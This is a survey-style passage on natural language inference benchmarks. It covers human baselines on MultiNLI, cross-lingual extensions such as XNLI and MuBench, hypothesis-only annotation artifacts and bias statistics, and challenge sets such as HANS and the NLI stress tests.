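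To measure human performance on GLUE's main tasks, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items per task. People scored 92.0% on MultiNLI's matched pairs and 92.8% on its mismatched pairs. Models reached that level about a year and a half after GLUE's launch. The 2018 and 2019 figures below come from Wang and colleagues, *BERT* (2018), *RoBERTa* (2019) and *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5.

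| Date | System | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| April 2018 | Best model in the GLUE paper | 76.9% | 76.7% |
| June 2018 | OpenAI's first GPT | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| October 2018 | BERT (large version) | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa (ensemble) | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| October 2019 | T5 (largest version) | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| May 2019 | People, majority of five | 92.0% | 92.8% |

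Nangia and Bowman call their human scores conservative, since trained experts would probably do better. On 500 items, the 0.8-point gap between the two human scores is only about four pairs. T5's result therefore matches the performance of lightly trained crowd workers, which is a lower standard than careful reading. Later leading models stayed near that level. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) puts GLUE's top entry, DeBERTa, at 99.9% of the human score on matched pairs and 98.7% on mismatched ones.

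The speed was largely due to the size of the training set. Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on smaller samples of MultiNLI and tested each version on both halves.

| Training pairs for BERT | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| 5,000 | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| 393,000 | 86.7% | 85.9% |

People scored 92% on MultiNLI after 20 examples. On RTE, a very similar task with far fewer training pairs, people scored 93.6% and BERT scored 70.1%.

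Williams and colleagues and Nangia and colleagues had both said that a gap between matched and mismatched scores might appear once models fitted the training genres more closely. In the same table, BERT did slightly better on the unseen genres when trained on little data and slightly worse when trained on all of it. That is the predicted direction, but the effect is small, and with about 10,000 pairs in each half, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly a point. The gap was larger on the test pairs where all five of Nangia and Bowman's annotators agreed. BERT scored 96.4% on the matched pairs and 90.8% on the mismatched ones, while people scored about 99% on both. These pairs are a subset of an already small sample, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

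Among the leading systems, the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy never grew beyond about a point, and researchers came to give it less attention. GLUE averages the two accuracies before adding MultiNLI to its overall score. *BERT* and *RoBERTa* mostly list only matched accuracy in experiments that compare versions of a model, and *MosaicBERT* (2023) reports only the matched figure by default. MultiNLI itself stayed popular, and according to *DeBERTa* (2020), it was the GLUE task that researchers used most often to follow the progress of pretrained models. Researchers also used it for training. *RoBERTa* reports better results on the small RTE set when starting from a model already fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

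By July 2019 the best average score on GLUE was 88.5, above the human score of 87.1, though people still did better on MultiNLI. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a harder set of tasks, without MultiNLI, to replace GLUE.

### Other languages

MultiNLI is entirely in English, and collecting hundreds of thousands of pairs in every language would be impractical. For *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) therefore paid for human translations of development and test data only, so that researchers could train a model on English MultiNLI and test it in other languages.

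MultiNLI's test labels were private, so XNLI collected 7,500 new English pairs using the same prompts and pool of workers, with 250 premises from each of the ten sources and three hypotheses per premise. Five-way voting produced a gold label for 93% of the new pairs, compared with 98% in MultiNLI. Professional translators then put the pairs into 14 more languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu, for a total of 112,500 pairs. They translated each premise and hypothesis separately so that the context of one would not affect the translation of the other. The translated pairs kept their English labels.

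A label copied from the English pair is right only if the translation preserves the relation between the sentences. In one pair, "upright" followed from "standing" in English, but the Chinese translator had written "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". To check how often this happened, Conneau and colleagues asked two bilingual annotators to relabel 100 pairs each in English and in French. The annotators matched the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, a difference of a few pairs, which suggests that translation into French changed few labels. The team did not run this check for Swahili or Urdu, where errors might be more frequent.

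They compared three ways of using English training data for another language. The first translates the training data by machine and trains a new model on it. The second translates each test pair into English and uses the English model. For the third, which needs no translation at test time, they trained an English BiLSTM on MultiNLI, froze it, and trained another network for each language to produce nearly the same vector for a sentence as the English network produces for its English translation. The English classifier can then use that vector directly.

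| Method | French | Chinese | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the training data | 68.3% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 56.6% |
| Translate the test pairs | 70.4% | 68.3% | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Align the sentence networks | 67.7% | 65.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |

The English score was 73.7%. Translating the test pairs worked best in every language, and its accuracy closely followed the quality of the translation system. The low scores for Swahili and Urdu therefore partly reflect the shortage of translated text to learn from. To align the networks, the team found 42,000 parallel sentences in Swahili and 64,000 in Urdu, compared with at least half a million in each of the other languages.

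The team also released the machine translations of the MultiNLI training set that it had made for the first method, and *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) has since added a Myanmar version. The sentences in all these versions are translated from American English, so, as Conneau and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show how people in other cultures write or what they would infer.

The largest extension so far is *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to translate several English benchmarks, including SNLI and MultiNLI, into other languages, covering 61 languages in total. GPT-4o then translated each item back into English and rated how well the meaning was preserved on a scale of 1 to 5. Items with low scores were translated again. GPT-4o also flagged items whose answer might change with the culture. The team deleted any item that failed in one language from all the others, which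 left 541,924 MultiNLI items, or 8,884 in each language.

Because GPT-4o was scoring its own translations, Han and colleagues had people rate 2,000 items from MuBench in each of 15 languages. The average score for preserved meaning ranged upward from 4.1, in Japanese, and was usually higher than GPT-4o's own. People did not check the other languages, which include the less widely used ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the MultiNLI items was 69.8%, about 11 points below its English score, and some of that gap may come from the translations. The team also removed culturally sensitive items, which avoids some wrong labels but means that MuBench, like XNLI, cannot show where speakers of different languages would draw different inferences.

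## Labels that can be guessed without reading the premise

An NLI label describes how two texts relate, so it shouldn't be possible to guess it from one text alone. In an example from *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018), the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool" is an entailment if the premise has two boys in the pool, and a contradiction if it has two women there. In the spring of 2018, Tsuchiya and two other groups independently reported that simple programs could guess about two-thirds of SNLI's labels from the hypotheses alone.

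### The hypothesis-only test

A hypothesis-only model is a text classifier trained on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. Researchers test it on new hypotheses and compare its score with that of a program that always guesses the most common label. If the hypotheses contained no clues to their labels, the two scores would be about the same.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. fastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right. Always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI it got 53.9% on matched pairs and 52.3% on mismatched ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar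 results. The word-feature classifier that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI in 2015 scored 78.2% using both sentences, only 11 points more than fastText scored with the hypothesis alone.

Tsuchiya used an even simpler program, a Naive Bayes model, which counts how often each word occurs under each label. It scored 63.3% on SNLI but 56.7% on SICK, exactly what always guessing the most common label would score. The two datasets draw on the same photo captions and have similar vocabularies. Tsuchiya suspected that the scores differed because SNLI's workers made up their hypotheses, while SICK's builders derived theirs by rule. SICK's training set is also about a hundred times smaller, so a classifier has less to learn from. However, Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that negation and word overlap do predict SICK's labels.

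Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the widest comparison in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), training a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows six of the ten datasets. The MultiNLI row uses the matched development set because the test labels were private.

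| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Written by crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.4% |
| SPR | Converted by software from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Adapted from science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| FN+ | Converted by software, with words replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
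| SICK | Derived from captions by rule | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The largest gains relative to always guessing the most common label were on the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote from scratch. Other datasets contained different kinds of clues. FN+, for example, replaces words in a sentence with possible paraphrases, and the bad replacements often break the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". In samples that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

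SPR's hypotheses are about properties of people and things in an event, and the model could label "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false without the premise. It did better on SPR than the best published system that saw both sentences. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different case because the model is using knowledge about the world, but they still think an interesting inference example should need its premise.

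### Where the clues come from

SNLI's workers had to write three sentences for each caption, and some ways of writing them are quicker than others. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate three of these ways with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock".

- The entailment is "There are at least three people on a loading dock". It leaves out everyone's sex and makes the number vaguer.
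- The neutral hypothesis is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". It adds a purpose that the caption doesn't mention.
- The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", which inserts a negation.

A worker who repeats such a strategy over hundreds of captions uses the same words for the same label. General words such as "animal" and "instrument" become signs of entailment, words that add detail, such as "tall", "favorite" and "because", become signs of neutral, and "nobody" and "never" become signs of contradiction. Other clues come from the subject matter of the captions, which mostly describe people doing things. A worker can contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person is asleep, and three of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues list for contradiction are "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". "Cat" is another sign of contradiction,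 probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

Some of the workers' habits match the sample sentences in their instructions. For a caption about two dogs, SNLI's sample entailment is "There are animals outdoors". It leaves out the number, and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset. The sample neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but nobody reran the task with a different one.

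To rank the words, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Suppose a dataset has 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in ten of them, nine of which are contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 9/300, or 0.03. The word's frequency is 10/300 and the label's is 100/300, and their product is about 0.011. Dividing 0.03 by that product gives a ratio of 2.7, so "nobody" occurs in contradictions 2.7 times as often as it would by chance. A ratio of 1 means the word and label are unrelated and gives a PMI of 0. With three equally common labels, the ratio can't exceed 3.

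A word that occurs only once always reaches that maximum, so rare words would fill the top of the list. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating. This lowers the ratio for "nobody" in the invented example to about 1.05, while a word with 3,000 occurrences in the same proportions would keep a ratio of about 2.5.

Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, which suggests that workers used many different strategies. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for longer phrases that predict labels. In SNLI's training set, 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions. "Tall human" occurs at least 500 times and is neutral 99.7% of the time. Few people would choose that phrase unprompted, so a small number of workers probably reused a formula, which SNLI's instructions had warned against. A classifier given only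 such phrases scored 64.4% on SNLI, close to fastText's score.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, because adding a detail takes more words, whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Many workers seem to have written entailments by cutting words from the caption. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis is already in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs. Length is less predictive in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres vary more.

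### Easy and hard pairs

Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier to divide the test sets. Pairs it labelled correctly without the premise are "easy", and the rest are "hard". They released the hard part of SNLI's test set, which is usually called SNLI-Hard. They also retrained three strong models of the time on the full training data and scored each on both parts. Two of the models were DAM, a small network that matches words between the two sentences, and DIIN, a larger one that compares the sentences in more detail.

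| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, hard | SNLI, easy | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, hard | MultiNLI matched, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 85.3% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% | 74.1% | 59.3% | 86.2% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% | 77.0% | 64.1% | 87.6% |

DIIN is 86.5% accurate on SNLI overall, but 93.4% accurate on pairs whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone and 72.7% accurate on the others. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models such as DIIN relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis and that researchers had overestimated them.

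The gap is good evidence that the headline scores were inflated, but it doesn't measure how much the models relied on clues. By definition, the fastText classifier got every hard pair wrong, so a model that copied it would score 0% on them. DIIN scored 72.7%, so it was using the premise for most of them. Some hard pairs may be difficult for unrelated reasons, such as odd wording or a doubtful label.

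Later models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 91.7% on SNLI's test set and 82.7% on SNLI-Hard. They also built a harder set of 327 pairs in which every telltale phrase points to the wrong label. One premise describes a bare-chested man, and the hypothesis begins "A gentleman with no chest hair". The right label is entailment, but "no" usually signals contradiction. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this set, compared with 98.9% on 1,760 pairs where the phrases point to the right label.

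Deleting the easy pairs from the training data can remove some clues but create new ones. If the nine contradictions with "nobody" were removed from the invented dataset, the word would occur only once, in a hypothesis that isn't a contradiction, and a model could learn that "nobody" rules contradiction out. Gururangan and colleagues make this point about "no" in the real data. They add that models can also learn real inferences from the easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal. Each pair is acceptable on its own, but some words occur too often under one label, so they suggest balancing the words across labels instead.

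Liu and colleagues removed every training pair containing a phrase that strongly predicted the label, which left 44% of SNLI's training set. ESIM trained on the remaining pairs scored 68.8% on their hard set, compared with 64.2% after training on a random sample of the same size. But training on all the data gave 68.2%, so the deletion barely improved accuracy on the hard pairs, and it lowered accuracy on the whole test set by nearly four points. Later researchers automated the choice of which examples to remove.

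### Whether a model uses the clues it could use

A high hypothesis-only score shows that many of a dataset's labels can be predicted without the premise, but a model given both sentences may still use both.

Tsuchiya tested this by training two LSTM models on complete pairs and then replacing every premise word in the test set with a symbol for an unknown word. He made his own split into easy and hard pairs, using the Naive Bayes model. The LSTM that read the two sentences separately got 66.0% of the easy pairs right and 33.7% of the hard ones. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a similar experiment with RoBERTa. With uninformative premises, its accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher on SNLI's easy pairs than on the hard ones, where it fell below chance. That LSTM and RoBERTa had clearly both learned the clues in the hypotheses, but the experiments don't show whether they rely on those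 clues when the premise is available.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise. They took pairs that a hypothesis-only model labelled correctly and edited each premise so that a different label became right. A model that followed the clue in the hypothesis would keep the old label. They found that the model still used the premise, even when the clue was strong, and concluded that a high hypothesis-only score doesn't justify saying that models trained on the data ignore the premise.

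Their study covered SNLI and one other inference dataset, with a single kind of model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks, datasets and ways of using a model, and found that some models still rely on one part of the input, depending on the task and the data. The two studies' findings are compatible if a model uses the premise when it can interpret it and otherwise relies on the hypothesis. That would also explain why scores drop on SNLI-Hard but don't collapse.

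### Whether a single word should ever predict the label

Everyone agrees that "nobody" shouldn't settle the label, but "animal" is less clear, because a sentence about an animal can follow from a sentence about a dog. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in any test of language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. They reason that meaning comes from how words combine, so a word on its own should leave all labels equally likely. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

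The main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, and a company that sorts reviews would be right to use it. For testing whether a program understands language, though, the word is a distraction, because it also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the dataset is for.

Gardner and colleagues also use a simple model of biased writing to explain why more data doesn't help. Imagine a two-label task in which examples containing "amazing" are really half positive and half negative. A person draws examples from this pool. Whenever "amazing" comes up with a negative label, the person throws the example back with probability *r* and draws again. For every positive example that gets through, only 1 − *r* negative ones do, so the positive share is

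1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With no bias, the share of positive examples is a half. It rises to two-thirds if the person rejects half of the negative examples, and to 1 if the person rejects all of them. The share doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more in the same way doesn't change the bias. Larger samples do reduce the random variation around it, which makes smaller biases statistically detectable. Gardner and colleagues use the model to describe the result and don't claim that people really work by rejecting examples.

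This led them to a test that takes a word's frequency into account, which the PMI ratio ignores. For a word that occurs *n* times, with a share *p* of those occurrences under one label, they calculate

z = (*p* − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / *n* )

In the invented example, "nobody" occurs ten times, nine of them in contradictions, and its z-score is about 3.8. A word that occurs 2,000 times, 40% of them under one label, has a z-score of 6.3, even though its PMI ratio is only 1.2. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will get high scores by chance. To allow for this, Gardner and colleagues used a strict threshold, which works out at about 5, and only the common word passes it.

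The test found far more biased words in SNLI than the PMI rankings had. The two words most strongly linked to the neutral label were "to" and "for", which often introduce a purpose. The word most strongly linked to entailment was "there", as in "There are animals outdoors".

To see whether models pick up these weaker clues, researchers fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it one-word inputs. The model's probability for entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher with the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than with the 50 most weakly tied. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect what the model does with a whole sentence.

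Requiring that nothing in the hypothesis alone predict the label would make NLI data less like ordinary text. A general statement is true in more situations than a specific one, so it follows from a given caption more often, however carefully people write. To remove that correlation, a builder would have to collect as many general hypotheses that don't follow from their captions as ones that do, which is reasonable for a test of understanding.

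### Habits and stereotypes

Hiring more writers should reduce bias, because one person's habits cancel out another's. Gardner and colleagues agree, but point out that it can't remove biases the writers share, such as those that come from following the same instructions.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) measured how much individual writers' habits matter in MultiNLI. They put an identifier for the writer in front of each pair before training BERT, and the model's accuracy on matched pairs rose from 82.9% to 84.5%. A writer's identity has nothing to do with whether one sentence follows from another, so the extra 1.6 points must come from knowing who wrote the example.

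The effect is small, however. BERT was poor at recognizing even MultiNLI's five most productive writers from their sentences. Geva and colleagues also tested it on examples by people whose work it hadn't seen in training. Across five groups of writers, its accuracy ranged from 4.6 points below to 2.5 points above its accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers, accuracy fell for every group, by up to 23 points. Geva and colleagues attribute the difference to MultiNLI's size and to its 380 writers sharing the work more evenly. They still recommend that different people write the training and test sets, which neither SNLI nor MultiNLI required.

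The workers also brought shared assumptions about people. *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017), published a year before the hypothesis-only papers, used pointwise mutual information to measure which hypothesis words went with which premise words in SNLI. The associations therefore came from the workers and not from the captions. Premises mentioning women were associated with "gossip", "husbands" and "bikinis" in the hypotheses, and premises mentioning men with "engineers" and "supervisors". For a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as the neutral hypothesis.

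The gender stereotypes looked strongest under the neutral label. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking people for something that *might* be true, with no photo to look at, encourages them to rely on stereotypes. A neutral label doesn't mean that the hypothesis is true, but they warn that a model might treat every neutral hypothesis as equally likely to be true or false, which would do the most harm to negatively stereotyped groups.

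### Changing how people write the hypotheses

Since many of the clues come from the writing task, researchers have tried changing it. Bowman's *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) compares five ways of collecting pairs, with 8,500 training examples for each. Some methods gave workers an existing "seed" sentence to start from. This largely removed the link between negation and contradiction that is strong in MultiNLI, especially when workers edited the premise, and no strong new link appeared in its place. Workers took three to four minutes per prompt under all five methods. The overall results were less encouraging, and a dataset with fewer words that give away the label isn't necessarily better for training models.

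In the subtitle of *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania and colleagues (2020) call this method "The Best of Bad Options". Gardner and colleagues suggest showing writers a picture instead of a text, or giving them random words to include. Gururangan and colleagues had proposed running a model during collection to flag overused strategies, which is similar to how Adversarial NLI was built.

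### When a language model writes the hypotheses

Language models now write much of the data that people once wrote, at far lower cost. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had four models from 2023 write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, using SNLI's original instructions. They checked 300 pairs from each model and dropped Google's PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI's workers.

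They then trained hypothesis-only versions of BERT on each set and tested each one on all the other sets. The scores below are from their shorter paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

| Training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
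| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses labeled 96% of new ones correctly without seeing a premise. The classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses labeled 72% of SNLI's own hypotheses correctly and 88% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 seems to use the same strategies as the workers, but more consistently. Given a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote "People are outdoors" for entailment and "Two women are swimming in a pool" for contradiction. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its contradictions.

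The resemblance could also come from the shared prompt, since several of the telltale words, such as "There" for GPT-4 and "couch" for Mistral, appear in its examples. The models may also have seen SNLI in training. Proebsting and Poliak found little overlap in wording between the machine-written and human hypotheses for the same captions, which makes copying unlikely but doesn't rule out paraphrase. They also read thousands of examples and judged that the content was different. The models also showed gender stereotypes like the workers'. The study used the models' unfiltered output and doesn't show what newer models would write.

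### Training a model to ignore the clues

The training method might compensate for clues that can't be removed from the data. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, trained a model on SNLI together with a second classifier that predicted the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis. They adjusted the model to make that classifier fail, which reduces the clues in the representation. This model beat the standard one on nine of twelve other test sets, though mostly by less than two points. But its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3% on SNLI-Hard, where the benefit should have been clearest. Their second method, which paired hypotheses with random premises during training, raised accuracy by 31 points on SICK but lowered it by 12 on SNLI-Hard.

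Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives a training example less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is about its label. With Mathew's settings, a pair on which that model is fully confident counts about a fifth as much as one for which it gives every label equal probability. Accuracy on SNLI's test set barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% of pairs to 45.0%.

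That is a small effect, and the paper's figures for it conflict. Even a perfect model agrees with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter is right, so the result depends on the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, which Mathew gives as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If the accuracy were 57.7%, a second model with 89.1% accuracy would have to agree with the hypothesis-only model on at least 46.8% of the same pairs, which is more than the reported 45.0%. If it were 45.8%, a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.8% of pairs, and the new model is already at about that level. Mathew also reports that the new model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

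## Test sets that isolate one wrong rule at a time

A hypothesis-only model can find clues only within the hypothesis. Other shortcuts involve both sentences, such as answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. Models that use this rule seldom lose points on an ordinary test set, because crowd workers wrote its pairs in the same way as the training pairs. To test for such shortcuts, researchers guess a rule that would score well on the benchmark and write pairs on which it gives the wrong answer. A model that relies on the rule fails on those pairs, however high its benchmark score.

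### HANS

The best-known example is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three rules, which they call heuristics.

| Heuristic | Rule | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
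| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is itself a special case of lexical overlap. All three often give the right answer. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

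McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because MultiNLI's training data rarely contradicts them. Among the nearly 400,000 training pairs, they found 2,158 that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn that such a negation means contradiction and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

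HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from templates. One template for the subsequence rule is "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", which produces "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". Each rule has ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs from each template. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" because it is absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each grammatical pattern the templates need.

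The labels are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both as non-entailment because the two can be hard to tell apart. If the judge helped the actor, for example, the actor may have helped the judge too, which suggests neutral, but many readers would take the sentence to mean that he didn't.

They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS without further training.

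| Heuristic | MultiNLI pairs that fit the rule | MultiNLI pairs that contradict it | BERT on HANS, rule right | BERT on HANS, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

DAM, ESIM and SPINN, a network that combines words along the sentence's parse tree, did worse overall than BERT. None scored above 11% on any group of pairs where the rule was wrong. BERT's few successes came from particular templates. It correctly labeled 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

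People found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97%. The 95 crowd workers averaged 76%, after the researchers dropped 105 others who failed at least one very easy control question. The workers scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, so their mistakes don't seem to come from any of the three rules.

### Changed words and added phrases

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) introduced a test set with premises from SNLI's training set. Each hypothesis is its premise with one word or short phrase replaced. "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data. Three crowd workers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs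 remained. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI test | Changed-word test |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual encoder (a stacked BiLSTM) | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |

WordNet is a hand-built dictionary of relations between words, such as synonyms and opposites. KIM's advantage over ESIM suggests that the other models mainly lacked knowledge of word meanings. ESIM got 96% of the color changes right but only 25% of the country changes and 3% of the planet changes. Its accuracy depended on how many contradictions in the training data had one of the two words in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. It was 40% for word pairs with no such examples, 71% for pairs with one to four, and over 98% for pairs with at least 100. ESIM can learn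 that Mexico isn't Peru, but it seems to need training examples for each pair of countries.

Contradictions make up 87% of the test set, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every model in the table. The neural models scored far below 87%. Glockner and colleagues say the set shouldn't be used for training or as the main test. The neural models did well on synonyms, where ESIM scored 99.7%, but Glockner and colleagues attribute this to the word overlap between the sentences, not to knowledge of synonyms.

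In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues began by reading 100 MultiNLI pairs that the best single system in the RepEval competition had got wrong. They attributed 29 of the errors to word overlap and 13 to negation, then used programs to generate six large tests. The last two columns show matched accuracy for that system and for the ensemble that won the competition.

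| Test | What the program does | Single system | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI pairs | – | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Antonyms | Replaces a word with its opposite ("I hate the Cinderella story") | 15.1% | 11.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | Changes a number or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2% | 30.3% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% | 52.4% |
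| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.2% | 63.7% |
| Spelling errors | Misspells one word of the hypothesis | 51.1% | 68.3% |

Naik and colleagues call the antonym and numerical tests *competence* tests because they require some reasoning. The three tests that add a phrase are *distraction* tests. Each phrase is always true, so adding it to either sentence can't change whether one follows from the other, and the original label still applies. The spelling test measures how well a model handles noise.

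The negation test shows how hard it is to isolate a single rule. It was meant to catch models that treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, but it increased wrong "neutral" answers rather than wrong "contradiction" answers. Naik and colleagues think this happened because the other words added to the hypothesis make it less similar to the premise. If so, the negation test mostly measures the same thing as the word overlap test.

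### A learned rule or unfamiliar data

People rarely end a sentence with "and true is true" or write "The lawyer by the actor ran", so a model might fail on such sentences because they are unfamiliar rather than because it has learned a wrong rule.

The direction of the errors suggests that the models weren't merely confused by HANS, because confusion would cause mistakes on both labels and they answered "entailment" almost every time. But HANS alone can't show that they follow a rule about word overlap. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short sentence about lawyers and actors would get the same scores. The stress tests help separate these explanations because they lower the overlap without changing the label. On the word overlap test, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33% to 85% of the ensemble's errors. Models lean towards "entailment"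 when overlap is high and "neutral" when it is low, as a rule about overlap would predict.

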